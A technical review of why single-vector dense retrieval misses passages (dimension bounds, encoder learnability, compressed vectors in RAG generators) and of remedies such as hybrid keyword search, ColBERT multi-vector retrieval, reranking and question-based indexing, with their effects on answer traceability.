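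Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, give the largest possible gap as n/√(k(n − 1)(n − k)). This approaches 1/√k when n is much larger than k, so the gap in a large corpus can barely exceed 1/√k.

This affects Weller and colleagues' most striking figures, which give their bound for k up to 1,000 at a margin of 0.1, or a gap of 0.2. In a large corpus, that gap is possible only up to k = 25. For k = 100, the largest possible gap is about 0.1, half the gap they assumed. The table below shows their bounds for 10 million passages, the highest possible margin, and the bound the same formula gives at that margin.

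| k | Bound at margin 0.1 | Highest possible margin | Bound at the highest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 dimensions | 0.35 | 24 dimensions |
| 10 | 61 dimensions | 0.16 | 74 dimensions |
| 100 | 521 dimensions | 0.05 | 410 dimensions |
| 1,000 | 4,257 dimensions | 0.016 | 2,452 dimensions |

The formula is still correct, but its results for k = 100 and k = 1,000 at a margin of 0.1 are misleading because no encoder can achieve that margin at those values of k. A reader could wrongly conclude from the figure of 4,257 that an encoder with 5,000 dimensions might succeed. Weller and colleagues used these large results to argue that the required dimensions already exceed those used in web search. With achievable margins, the requirement for k = 100 falls within the range of ordinary encoders, while the one for k = 1,000 remains high.

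Perpendicular vectors need one dimension per passage, which would be 21 million for DPR. Bangachev and colleagues proved that vectors can come close to the best possible margin with far fewer dimensions, on the order of k log n. They also proved that a margin on the order of 1/√k needs about that many, so the number of dimensions required for such a margin is known up to a constant factor.

The proof starts with vectors that have the best margin and projects them at random into a space with fewer dimensions, which changes lengths only slightly. If the vector of every unwanted passage is reversed, a question vector with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has a length of at least m. The projection therefore has to preserve only the lengths of these averages. There are infinitely many of them, but each is close enough to an average of a limited number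 of vectors.

Because the required number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of n, a corpus a thousand times the size of DPR's would need only about 41% more dimensions for the same k. For DPR's corpus and k = 20, k ln n is about 337. The theorem multiplies this by a constant that Bangachev and colleagues don't specify, so it doesn't establish that 768 dimensions are enough.

A short calculation shows that 768 dimensions are enough to place 21 million passages so that any two can be the top results for some question vector. If each passage is given a random vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, the chance that two such vectors have an inner product above t is at most e^(−384t²), and the chance of one below −t has the same bound. There are about 2.2 × 10^14 pairs, and about 4.6 × 10^21 ways to combine a pair with a third passage. Multiplying these counts by the chances shows that, in most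 random draws, no pair has an inner product below −0.30, and no third passage scores above 0.37 with the question vector midway between any pair. The two wanted passages then score at least 0.59 each, so every pair has a margin of at least 0.11.

Random vectors can therefore handle all pairs from 21 million passages in 768 dimensions, whereas the curve fitted by Weller and colleagues puts the limit at 1.7 million. The curve apparently reflects the limits of one training method rather than those of the space. Bangachev and colleagues found the same when they repeated the direct tuning for pairs in small experiments. DPR's type of loss, which divides probability among the passages, needed more dimensions as passages were added. A different loss, which classifies each question and passage separately as a match or not, succeeded with close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost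 regardless of the number of passages, and gave larger margins. The team hasn't tested whether this loss has the same advantage in encoders that work from text.

### What the stored vectors could support

The proofs assume that passage vectors can be placed freely, but a real encoder has to place them according to the passages' text. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) therefore took passage vectors from two existing encoders and asked what recall the best possible question vectors could achieve. They call this maximum the geometric capacity of the index.

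For each question, a program was given the right passages and searched for a vector that ranked them above all the others. The program may miss the best vector, so its results are lower bounds on the capacity. These results were then compared with the recall of question encoders given only the question. In both cases, the number of passages retrieved equaled the number of right ones.

The 20 datasets included LIMIT, 12 sets of complex questions from the BRIGHT benchmark and 7 sets from the more varied BEIR benchmark. The two encoders were DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT with 768 numbers per vector, and a Qwen3 encoder with 4 billion weights and 2,560 numbers per vector. With either encoder, capacity was above 95% on 17 of the 20 datasets.

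The question encoders fell far short of this. Even after Wikum and colleagues trained them on part of each dataset's questions, the encoders exceeded 50% recall on the remaining questions in only 3 of the 20 datasets. On BRIGHT, the Qwen3 encoder averaged 98.2% on the questions it had trained on and 24.5% on new ones. It had memorised vectors for particular questions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

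The contrast was clearest on LIMIT. The table shows recall as a share from 0 to 1. There were 700 training questions and 300 new ones.

| Retriever on LIMIT | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric capacity, either encoder | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DistilBERT, trained | 0.439 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, trained | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, trained | 1.000 | 0.998 |

For every new question, there was a vector that would have found both correct texts, but the trained Qwen3 encoder almost never produced one. The answers to the new questions came from the same 46 texts that the encoder had been trained on. But it had not learned a general way to get from the name of a thing to how that thing affects the vector of a text listing dozens of likes. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a separate vector for each word piece, so it can match the thing named in the question directly with the same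 words in a text.

This advantage may be limited to tests where questions and relevant documents share words. On BRIGHT, where they often share few, the trained GTE-ModernColBERT averaged only about 18% on new questions, less than the much larger Qwen3 encoder. Its success on LIMIT doesn't mean that single vectors lack capacity, since their capacity on that test was perfect.

Passage vectors can have high capacity and still be useless for new questions. The random vectors in the calculation above have perfect capacity for every question with two right passages, but they contain nothing about the text, so no question encoder could use them on a new question. Wikum and colleagues kept the passage vectors fixed and trained only the question side, so part of the failure may lie in how the passage encoder arranged its vectors. In the earlier experiment on birthplaces by Sciavolino and colleagues,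 retraining DPR's passage encoder helped far more than retraining its question encoder.

The main exception to the high capacities is TREC-COVID, a set of questions about the pandemic, and it fits the theory. It has an average of 494 right documents per question, and its capacity was 49% with DistilBERT and 74% with the longer Qwen3 vectors. The number of dimensions may limit which documents can be found here, although the program may also have missed better vectors.

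### When a good question encoder is hard to learn

Training could fail because nobody has found the right method yet, or because the task itself is hard to learn. Wikum and colleagues proved that the task can be hard to learn even when a simple, perfect question encoder exists.

In this construction, a question is a list of keywords, and each document has a short code of zeros and ones. A hidden rule turns the question into the code of the documents it should retrieve. Each digit of the code depends on whether the question contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Suppose the keywords for one digit are "waterproof" and "insulated". The question "waterproof insulated jacket" contains both, so the digit is 0. "Lightweight waterproof jacket" contains one, so the digit is 1. Changing one word in the question can change many digits and lead to completely different documents.

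A small neural network with one hidden layer can follow such a rule perfectly, but discovering the rule is difficult. Wikum and colleagues consider learners that receive only averages over the training data, each with a small error. They construct a family of exponentially many rules in which any two agree on a random question no more often than expected by chance. Each average can rule out only a few of these rules, so the number of averages a learner needs to do better than random retrieval grows exponentially with the number of keywords.

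Under certain conditions on precision and batch size, this kind of learner includes gradient descent, the usual way to train encoders. A learner that can use individual examples avoids the problem, because with twice as many examples as keywords it can almost certainly find the rule by solving a system of equations. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their task is contrived. People who add "insulated" to a search for a jacket usually want similar jackets, and encoders do well because similar questions tend to have similar answers. The proof shows that training may not find the right vectors even when there are enough dimensions for them to exist, but it can't establish that this is why encoders fail on BRIGHT.

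### Questions that combine conditions

For some questions, single vectors need a very large number of dimensions. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied questions with several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways. For example, a shopper might want a jacket that is red or blue, made of wool or down, and suitable for rain or snow.

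Multi-vector retrieval can give each condition in a question its own vector, match it with the best of the document's vectors, and average the match scores. In the construction by Agarwal and colleagues, a condition adds the same amount however many ways the document meets it, and nothing if the document doesn't meet it. A document that meets every condition therefore always scores higher than one that misses any.

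A single inner product has trouble checking that a passage meets every condition in a query when a condition can be met in more than one way. Suppose a query asks for a wool jacket for rain, in either red or blue. If the inner product adds up the matches, a wool jacket that comes in both colors gets three points even if it is useless in rain, the same score as a red wool jacket made for rain. Agarwal and colleagues proved that under any encoding, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the number of conditions, m, when each can be met in 4m² ways. The total size of the multi-vector representation grows only as a fixed power of m.

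This is consistent with the rule that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough, because k, the number of relevant documents, is itself exponential here. The proof also requires a collection far larger than any real one, because even with only two conditions, it must include every possible combination of about 772 million yes-or-no attributes. The proof establishes a difference between the two methods, but not a threshold that a shop with 50,000 products would reach.

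Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a test of about that size, called ANDOR, with 50,000 invented products and questions of this form. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector ones before training on the task, and about twice as high afterward. One of the models, Jina Embeddings v4, can produce either kind of representation. The gap remained when they trained both kinds together, so differences in model size or training data are unlikely to be the cause.

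That is better evidence for a limit of single vectors than LIMIT provides. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the theory behind LIMIT doesn't show that the test itself needs many dimensions, and they write that training on the task can recover much of the gap on LIMIT. The scores Wikum and colleagues report on new questions suggest that their training method doesn't recover much of it. But the proof doesn't set a minimum number of dimensions for ANDOR's collection either, so the gap on ANDOR could still come partly from how hard the task is for single-vector encoders to learn.

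### What longer vectors buy

In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) measured how extra dimensions affect encoders that work from ordinary text. They trained 13 models from two families, with 4 million to 1 billion weights, and gave each model vectors of several lengths, up to 16 times its usual length. Their error measure falls when the encoder gives the right passage a higher probability.

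On questions like those in training, the error followed a power law as the vectors got longer, falling quickly at first and then more slowly towards a floor. Larger models had lower floors. On MS MARCO, the fitted floor was 0.128 for a BERT model with 4 million weights and 0.018 for one with 109 million. Once a small model is near its floor, longer vectors reduce the error only slightly, and switching to a larger model helps more.

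Longer vectors helped less consistently on two tasks unlike the training data, finding legal statutes and finding scientific papers from a description. They usually improved the results, but in some cases they made them worse. Having too few dimensions can't explain those declines, because a longer vector can represent everything a shorter one can.

Accuracy can collapse suddenly when vectors are very short. In *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) studied lists of comparisons such as "item A is closer to B than to C". They proved that for some lists, an arrangement in D dimensions can get every comparison right, but no arrangement in a certain fraction of D dimensions gets noticeably more than half right, which is what random placement achieves. Their lists are random, unlike comparisons between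 real texts, so real encoders should lose accuracy more gradually. In experiments they cite, removing a random half of the numbers in each vector reduced text encoders' performance by less than 10%, while removing more than about 90% caused a rapid drop.

For DPR's corpus, the geometric limit becomes serious when a question has hundreds of relevant passages. Under the bound that Weller and colleagues proved, 768 dimensions can't give every set of k relevant passages the best possible margin once k is above about 200. For k = 1,000, the margin can't exceed about 6 × 10^−7, which is too small to preserve when each number is stored in 8 bits. A lawyer who wants every decision that cites a certain statute might run into this limit. Most questions put to a question-answering system have one or a few relevant passages, and the bound allows an ample margin for those.

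The failures on rare names, negation and numbers therefore come mainly from what the encoders have learned. Further training made DPR far better at birthplace questions without longer vectors, and the Qwen3 encoder failed on new LIMIT questions even though vectors that would have found the right passages existed. A company whose search misses such passages is unlikely to fix the problem just by using longer vectors.

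## How does loss in the vectors affect the answer and its trail?

In an ordinary RAG system, the search uses vectors only to select passages, and the generator receives the original text. If a passage's vector doesn't reflect a detail such as a birthplace or a "not", the search may miss the passage, but if it finds the passage, the generator still receives that detail.

When vectors are used only to choose which passages the generator reads, detail lost from a vector can cause the search to miss a relevant passage. The generator may then fill the gap from memory or from a less suitable passage, but a poor vector can't garble a quotation, because the generator never receives the vector. Some systems instead give the generator compressed vectors in place of the text. In those systems, a detail can disappear even when the search has found the right passage.

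*CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats the usual split, in which systems search with vectors but answer from text, as a design flaw, partly because the system has to process each passage twice. But the split helps anyone who wants to trace an answer, because the list of sources accurately records the text that the generator received, although it doesn't show what the search missed.

### Wrong answers with sources attached

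Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system finds the right passage for 80% of questions. When it does, the generator answers correctly 90% of the time. When it doesn't, the generator answers correctly 12% of the time, from memory or from clues in other passages. Out of 1,000 questions, the system would answer 744 correctly, 720 with the right passage and 24 without it.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
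|---|---|---|
| Search found the right passage | 720 | 80 |
| Search missed the right passage | 24 | 176 |

The system answers 744 of 1,000 questions correctly. For 176 of the 256 wrong answers (69%), the search missed the relevant passage. All 1,000 answers still come with sources, because the search always returns something.

In the 80 cases where the generator had the right passage and still answered wrongly, a careful reader can open that passage and correct the mistake. In the other 176 cases, the listed sources don't contain the correction. The reader may notice that none of them supports the answer. But one of them may well support it, as the overruled abortion decision did for Lexis+ AI, and then the wrong answer will pass the reader's check.

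If the search found the right passage for 90% of questions instead of 80%, accuracy would rise to 82.2%, almost as high as the 82.4% it would reach if the generator never made a mistake with the right passage. The balance of errors differs in other systems. In the legal test by Magesh and colleagues, errors of reading and reasoning contributed to more of Westlaw's hallucinations than poor search did.

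### Questions that need several passages

If a question needs five passages and the search finds each one with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the search will find all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Average recall is 90%, but about four in ten answers rest on incomplete evidence. To find all five passages for 90% of such questions, the search would have to find each one 97.9% of the time.

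Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since Taghavi and colleagues found that each retriever repeatedly misses certain subjects. Depending on how much the misses overlap, the search would find all five passages between 50% of the time (if no two misses ever happened together) and 90% of the time (if all five always did).

Citations don't show when an answer has left something out. Suppose five courts have ruled on a contract clause, and the answer correctly names four of them and cites a supporting decision for each. Citation precision and citation recall are both 100%, because both are calculated only from what the answer contains.

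The arguments for accuracy and traceability both assume that the search returns the evidence, and selection loss breaks that assumption. It does not change the corpus or the record of retrieved passages, but it indirectly weakens the other premises. Without the evidence, a generator is more likely to rely on its memory or copy from a similar passage that lacks the evidence, and a reader has less to check the answer against.

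### Claims that something doesn't exist

If a lawyer asks whether any court has enforced a certain kind of clause, one decision in which a court did so answers the question, and the lawyer can open it. The claim that no court has refused to enforce the clause is much harder to support, because it is about every decision in the corpus. Even if a search retrieves twenty decisions in which courts enforced the clause, a court may have refused in another, so the retrieved passages can't establish the claim unless they include the whole corpus.

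Medical questions often have this form too. A doctor might ask whether a new drug interacts with one that the patient already takes. The system retrieves a good article on each drug, but neither article mentions the other drug, so the generator writes that there is no known interaction. The warning is in a third passage, a long list of drugs that affect the same liver enzyme. The system misses this passage because its vector mostly reflects the enzyme. The doctor would see the same answer and the same two links if the drugs were safe together.

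The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) calls traceable answers particularly valuable in healthcare, finance and law, where people have to justify and audit decisions. In these fields, missing an exception can also reverse the answer.

An unsuccessful search is still evidence, and how strong it is depends on the retriever. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a contrary case exists, and the search would find such a case 80% of the time. After a search that finds none, the chance falls to

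0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) = 7.9%.

If the search finds such a case only half the time, the chance is still 17.6%. The lawyer needs this miss rate to judge the result, but the list of sources doesn't include it. A vendor could estimate it by testing the product on questions with known contrary cases.

Exact keyword search has the advantage of being able to show that no document in the corpus contains a certain phrase, though a court may have made the same point in other words. Dense retrieval has no natural boundary between matches and non-matches, so a system that uses it can properly report only that it found no contrary case among the passages it retrieved.

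### Why the search chose one passage and not another

A reader also can't tell from the similarity score why a passage ranked where it did. Researchers have tried to explain the rankings by translating the vectors into words or named features.

BERT learned its representations by guessing hidden words, and its final component turns a vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, applied this component to DPR's vectors without further training. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme Court?", the top words included "justices" and "nine", the correct answer.

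On Natural Questions, 63% of the words shared by a question and its correct passage were among the top 20 words for the question's vector, and 53% were among the top 20 for the passage's vector. Before DPR's training, the figures were 16% and 8%. Shared words evidently remain very important to dense retrieval.

The same method suggests why some searches fail. In one failed search, the right passage had the name "Michael" in its title, but the name ranked low among the words recovered from the passage's vector. Ram and colleagues call this "token amnesia" and found that it correlates with failures on rare names. When they added exact-word information back to the vectors, one strong retriever's average score on the BEIR benchmark rose only from 43.1% to 44.1%. Either lost words account for a small part of the failures, or this repair restores few of those words.

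Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model can then describe each feature by comparing the texts where that feature is strongest. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) and *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applied this technique to retrieval.

*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains a score by listing the features that the question and the passage share. In one example, a standard sparse autoencoder matched a question about Marx's account of profit to the right passage through vague features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval gave "Surplus value and capitalist profit", which is specific enough for a reader to use.

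To test whether such features matter, they erased the shared ones from the passage's vector and recomputed the score. The average score fell on all seven test collections, and by more than when they erased the standard autoencoder's features. This is good evidence that the features as a group influence the score, but it doesn't confirm the description of each feature.

In the Marx example, two of the three shared features, including the one about surplus value, were inactive in the passage's own vector. They were active only in extra vectors that small networks had predicted for a summary of the passage, its possible uses, and questions it could answer. The description is therefore partly an interpretation of the passage rather than a direct account of its ranking score.

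Both methods need a question and a particular passage. A developer who knows a passage was missed can use them to investigate why it ranked low, but a reader can't use them to discover a missing passage that nobody knows about.

### Generators that receive vectors

Some newer systems compress the passages before the generator receives them, mainly to save time. A language model first turns each word piece of its input into a vector. A system can skip this step for the passages and insert vectors it prepared in advance, each representing many word pieces.

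Two systems from 2024 established the basic approach. xRAG takes the single vector that the retriever already has for a passage and uses a small network to convert it into the generator's format. COCOM represents each passage as several vectors and trains the compressor and the generator together.

CLaRa, which Apple and the University of Edinburgh developed, uses the same vectors for part of the search and for the answer. With 16-fold compression, it works like this:

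1. The system splits the documents into passages of up to 256 word pieces.
2. A compressor, built on a language model such as Mistral-7B, processes each passage followed by 16 special markers. The system keeps the last layer's numbers for these markers, so the passage becomes 16 vectors.
3. The system stores the vectors before anyone asks a question.
4. When a question arrives, an ordinary dense retriever selects 20 passages. Another part of the model turns the question into 16 vectors, and the system keeps the five passages whose vectors are most similar to them.
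5. The generator receives the vectors of these five passages together with the question, and writes the answer. It never receives the passages' words.

To train the compressor, He and colleagues had a language model write questions, answers and paraphrases for two million Wikipedia documents. The compressor learned to keep what the generator needed to reproduce what the language model had written. As with DPR, training does little to preserve a detail that no training example depends on.

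REFRAG, which Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) developed mainly at Meta, compresses every 8, 16 or 32 word pieces into one vector. It can also leave some parts of the passages as text, and a small model learns by trial and error which parts to leave.

### The cost in accuracy and the gain in speed

Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026) give the best comparison of these methods in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*. They tested several, including their own DEX-Comp, with Mistral-7B as the generator and five retrieved passages per question. The table shows average accuracy on five question sets, as judged by another language model.

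| What the generator received | Word pieces per vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | none | 70.5% |
| Full text, after reinforcement learning | none | 76.8% |
| COCOM | 16 | 44.3% |
| xRAG | 128 | 49.0% |
| PISCO | 16 | 67.7% |
| DEX-Comp | 128 | 68.5% |
| DEX-Comp | 16 | 72.5% |

The early systems lost more than 20 points, and the newer ones have recovered most of that. Compression still loses about four points when the compressed and full-text systems get the same training. Guo and colleagues emphasise that DEX-Comp at 16-fold compression beats the full-text system, but in that comparison only DEX-Comp had reinforcement learning. The same reinforcement learning raised the full-text system to 76.8%.

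CLaRa's compressor scored 39.0% at 16-fold compression against 37.7% for full text, but it had been trained on questions of this kind and the full-text model had not. When the test included the right passage among the five, full text scored 64.2%, 32-fold compression 61.5% and 128-fold compression 55.5%. The loss at 128-fold compression was under two points on Natural Questions but almost 15 on MuSiQue, where answers depend on several facts. Averages that include simple questions can therefore understate the loss on questions like MuSiQue's.

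Lin and colleagues compared REFRAG with a text system under the same time limit, which allowed REFRAG eight compressed passages and the text system one uncompressed passage. REFRAG gained 1.22% on average over 16 tasks, but it scored lower than the text system on Natural Questions (23.0% against 24.0%) and on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ (3.3% against 29.2%). Exact-match scoring may explain some of the BoolQ result.

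Compression makes answering much faster. With 30 passages, DEX-Comp reduced the wait for the first word piece of the answer from 4.8 seconds to 0.2. REFRAG cut that wait by a factor of up to 30.85. CLaRa took about 0.5 seconds to write an answer, compared with 1.3 seconds from text. Compressing beyond 16-fold made CLaRa no faster.

### What disappears in compression

To find out what CLaRa's vectors keep, He and colleagues had the model rewrite documents from the vectors alone. The rewrites of new documents contained 60% of the names and other entities in the originals with 4-fold compression, and 52% with 256-fold compression. These figures may understate what the vectors hold, because the model had learned to paraphrase rather than copy. A standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed at about 91 out of 100 throughout, so it barely reflected the lost names.

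In one of the paper's examples, a small change in wording turns a plan into a fact. The original document says a navy helicopter "will utilize" a mine-clearing system called Archerfish, but the version rewritten from the vectors says the helicopter "is equipped with" it. The vectors may have lost the future tense, or the model may have dropped it while writing, and nobody can tell which by looking at the 4,096 numbers in each vector.

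Compression can also keep a model from following instructions. In *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave a model a passage about the naval officer Olaf Hustvedt and told it to ignore the passage and output a meaningless string of letters. The model did so when it received the passage as text, but reproduced the passage when it received compressed vectors. They trace this to training that rewards the compressor for making the whole passage recoverable, which leads the generator to give the vectors too much weight relative to the instruction.

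Their remedy is to compress each passage only after the question arrives, so that the vectors can hold the information the question needs. This reduced computation and delay by 34% to 85% compared with full text, but the system can no longer prepare its vectors in advance. As another compromise, *AdaMem* (2026) divides a fixed number of vectors among the passages and gives more to those that seem most useful.

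A system could also try to detect when a vector is inadequate and use the text instead. In *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly from text and replaced the text with xRAG's single vector. They trained small classifiers to predict which answers would become wrong. The classifiers scored about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That could prevent some wrong answers, but it is too weak to guarantee that a vector holds what the question needs. The classifiers did worse when they weren't given the question, which makes sense because whether a vector is adequate depends on what is asked.

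### Checking an answer against text the generator never received

Such a system can still record which passage each vector came from and link to it, so readers can check whether the passage supports the answer, and citation correctness remains testable. But the generator received the vectors instead of the passage's text. If the answer contradicts the passage, the compressor may have lost the detail, the generator may have misinterpreted the vectors, or the answer may have come from the generator's memory. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) lists as a drawback of such methods the difficulty of determining which facts the vectors preserve, or where information was lost when an answer fails.

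Tests of citation faithfulness also become coarser. A developer can still remove all of a passage's vectors and measure how the answer changes. But in a system like CLaRa, where every vector can contain information from the whole passage, removing one vector isn't equivalent to removing one sentence.

A related problem already occurs when passages are compressed into shorter text. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) used a program to summarise retrieved passages to about 8% of their length and had a generator cite the summaries. Citation precision was 0.86 when measured against the summaries, but only 0.12 when measured against the original sentences. When the generator received the full passages instead, its precision against the original sentences was 0.51.

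Mody calls this "attribution laundering", because a claim gets credit for agreeing with a summary that the source may not support. The size of the gap is uncertain because a single model both looked for matching source sentences and scored the citations, no human checked its judgements, and a failed match doesn't prove that the source lacks support. The study didn't test compression into vectors, where a similar gap would be harder to investigate because there is no summary to read.

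*LatentRAG* (2026) extends the approach to systems that search several times before they answer. Such a system normally writes out its reasoning and each search query, which a developer can read afterwards. LatentRAG replaces both with vectors and cuts the total delay by 90%, but it appears to be worse at producing exact wording. Its developers can translate the vectors into lists of related words, but these are much less informative than the queries.

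The designers mainly reply that most retrieved text is irrelevant to the question, so processing all of it wastes time and memory. Lin and colleagues add that REFRAG can keep the most important pieces as text, which leaves at least that part of the input readable. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* likewise recommends combining compressed vectors with traceable retrieval. For a fixed corpus, *EnComp* (2026) recommends vectors prepared in advance and a generator trained to use them. Where people need to inspect the evidence, it recommends a method that selects sentences from the original text.

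Keeping the text takes almost no extra storage. At 16 bits per number, CLaRa's 16 vectors for a passage take up about 131 kilobytes, while the passage itself takes up little more than one. A reader can then still check an answer against the text, and the system could make its own comparison before it displays each citation, though this would use up some of the time it has saved. Neither check can show which details of the passage were available to the generator when it wrote the answer.

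## Which changes recover what single vectors miss?

A different kind of search may find passages that a vector search misses. The simplest change is to add a keyword search.

### Adding a keyword search

Keyword search can find the rare names, exact figures and quoted phrases that a passage's vector may not reflect. Because BM25 and DPR return largely different passages, a system that uses both has many more candidates.

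It then has to merge two ranked lists whose scores are on different scales. Mala and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. One rescales each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted sum. Another, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only the ranks:

score(p) = 1/(c + r₁(p)) + 1/(c + r₂(p))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the passage's ranks in the two lists, and the constant c keeps the top few ranks from dominating. If c is 60, a passage that ranks fifth in both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031. A passage that ranks first in the keyword list but is missing from the vector list scores 1/61, or 0.016, which is less than the 0.018 scored by a passage ranked 50th in both lists. Merging can therefore push down a passage that only one method found, even though it is meant to recover such passages.

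*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) reports that earlier research has repeatedly found that combined search beats either method alone. The paper also tests a more selective combination on facts that differ only in a detail, such as how strongly a cancer drug inhibits one protein or another. Vector search alone ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time. The paper's system measures how similar the retrieved candidates are to one another, and if their average similarity exceeds 0.85, it looks up the exact subject and property instead. This raised accuracy to 100%, but it works only if someone has already turned the documents into structured records.

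Combined search needs a second index, which takes little compute to build with BM25. Combined search also makes the ranking slightly easier to explain, because anyone can see which words contributed to a passage's keyword score. A neural network can also produce the keyword index. SPLADE, for example, gives a passage weights for related words that it doesn't contain, so a passage with "villain" could match a question with "bad guy".

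### One vector for each word

Multi-vector retrieval keeps a vector for every word piece of a passage. ColBERT, the best-known example, compares each word piece of the question with all those of the passage, takes the best match for each, and adds up the results:

S(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the vector for the i-th word piece of the question, and vⱼ is the vector for the j-th word piece of the passage. The table shows an example calculation, using invented similarities, for the question "Who played Sauron?" and the passage "Baker portrayed Sauron".

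| | Baker | portrayed | Sauron | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| played | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sauron | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The score is 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.4. If "Saruman" matches "Sauron" at only 0.7, the text "Lee portrayed Saruman" scores 2.1. The wrong name lowers the score however well the other words match. Unrelated sentences also lower the score less than they would with a single vector, because adding them can't reduce a word's best match. In a real system, though, they slightly change the vectors of the words around them.

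The formula doesn't account for whether the matching words belong together. "Lee portrayed Saruman, a servant of Sauron" would also score 2.4, although it doesn't answer the question. In practice, each word's vector reflects its context, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, compared retrievers on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 very difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, searched the collection more than 30 times before answering each question. Its accuracy was 52.1% with ColBERTv2, 41.7% with the largest Qwen3 encoder and 40.6% with RepLLaMA, another large single-vector encoder. RepLLaMA is the fairer comparison because it was trained on the same questions as ColBERTv2, though ColBERTv2 is far smaller. BM25 did better than all three,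 at 57.2%.

The main drawback of storing a vector for each word piece is the space it takes. With roughly 130 word pieces per passage and 128 numbers per vector at 16 bits each, DPR's 21 million passages need about 700 GB, compared with 65 GB for one full-size vector per passage. ColBERTv2 compresses its vectors to reduce this. MUVERA converts each set of vectors into one long vector that gives approximately the same scores, so an ordinary index can search it. Agarwal and colleagues list several commercial vector databases that now support multi-vector search directly.

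Matches between words are easier to audit than a single inner product because they show which words in the passage raised its score. They do not show whether the passage supports an answer.

### Reordering the candidates

A reranker processes the question together with one candidate passage, so it can compare "over 15%" with "20%" or detect a "not". One model that Meng and colleagues tested, monoT5, is trained to output "true" or "false" for each pair, and the probability of "true" becomes the passage's new score. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b answered correctly when monoT5 reordered different numbers of candidates.

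| First search | No reranker | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 68.9% |
| SPLADE | 51.6% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 41.7% | 47.1% | 54.1% | 55.9% |

Reranking 50 candidates raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points with each of the three retrievers. But a reranker can't recover a passage that the first search missed. With the Qwen3 encoder and 50 reranked candidates, accuracy was still below that of BM25 without a reranker.

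*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs the questions from an older test, BrowseComp, with a fixed collection of documents, which makes it possible to measure how high a retriever ranks the evidence. With the full question as the query, the Qwen3 encoder placed 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five and 47.7% in its top 100. A reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives, so even a perfect one given those 100 would miss more than half of the evidence.

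Rerankers are slow because they run once per candidate. With 50 candidates per search and about 28 searches, monoT5 runs about 1,400 times for one question. A larger model that writes out its reasoning before it scores a passage had no clear advantage. In one case, it treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as a single concept and misjudged the passage. Reranking doesn't change the passages' text, so readers can still check the sources. But the final order depends on a score that nobody can break down into words.

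### Indexing a passage under more than its own text

A passage containing the phrase "during the filming" may need a title or an introductory sentence before a search can connect it to *The Lord of the Rings*. Taghavi and colleagues improved rankings by adding such background text.

Vake, Vičič and Tošić (2026), in *Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, indexed each passage under questions it could answer. A language model writes the questions in advance, using full names so that each one makes sense without the passage. The system stores a vector for every question and links it to the original passage. At search time, it compares the user's question with the stored questions.

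This helps for two reasons. Questions tend to lie closer to other questions in the vector space than to statements. A passage that covers several facts can also have a separate vector for each, so the facts no longer dilute one another.

On average across six test collections, the share of needed information that the search retrieved rose by about 16 percentage points, and the share of retrieved passages that were relevant rose by about 20. The largest gains, of more than 40 points, came from a collection with only 80 questions. On MS MARCO, the method did slightly worse than ordinary search when each retrieved only one passage.

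Most of the computation happens in advance and takes one language model call per passage, or 21 million calls for DPR's corpus. The index also grows with the number of generated questions. A related method has the model write a hypothetical answer to each user's question, then searches with that answer instead of the question. This delays every search and works poorly on subjects the model's training data covers poorly.

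Extra questions or an added introduction may still leave a detail unsearchable. Vake and colleagues told their model to write questions about the passage's main points, so a birthplace mentioned in passing might not get one. Their system gives the generator the original passage, so answers can still be traced to the source. If a system also gave the generator the added text, an error in that text could enter the answer without appearing in any source.

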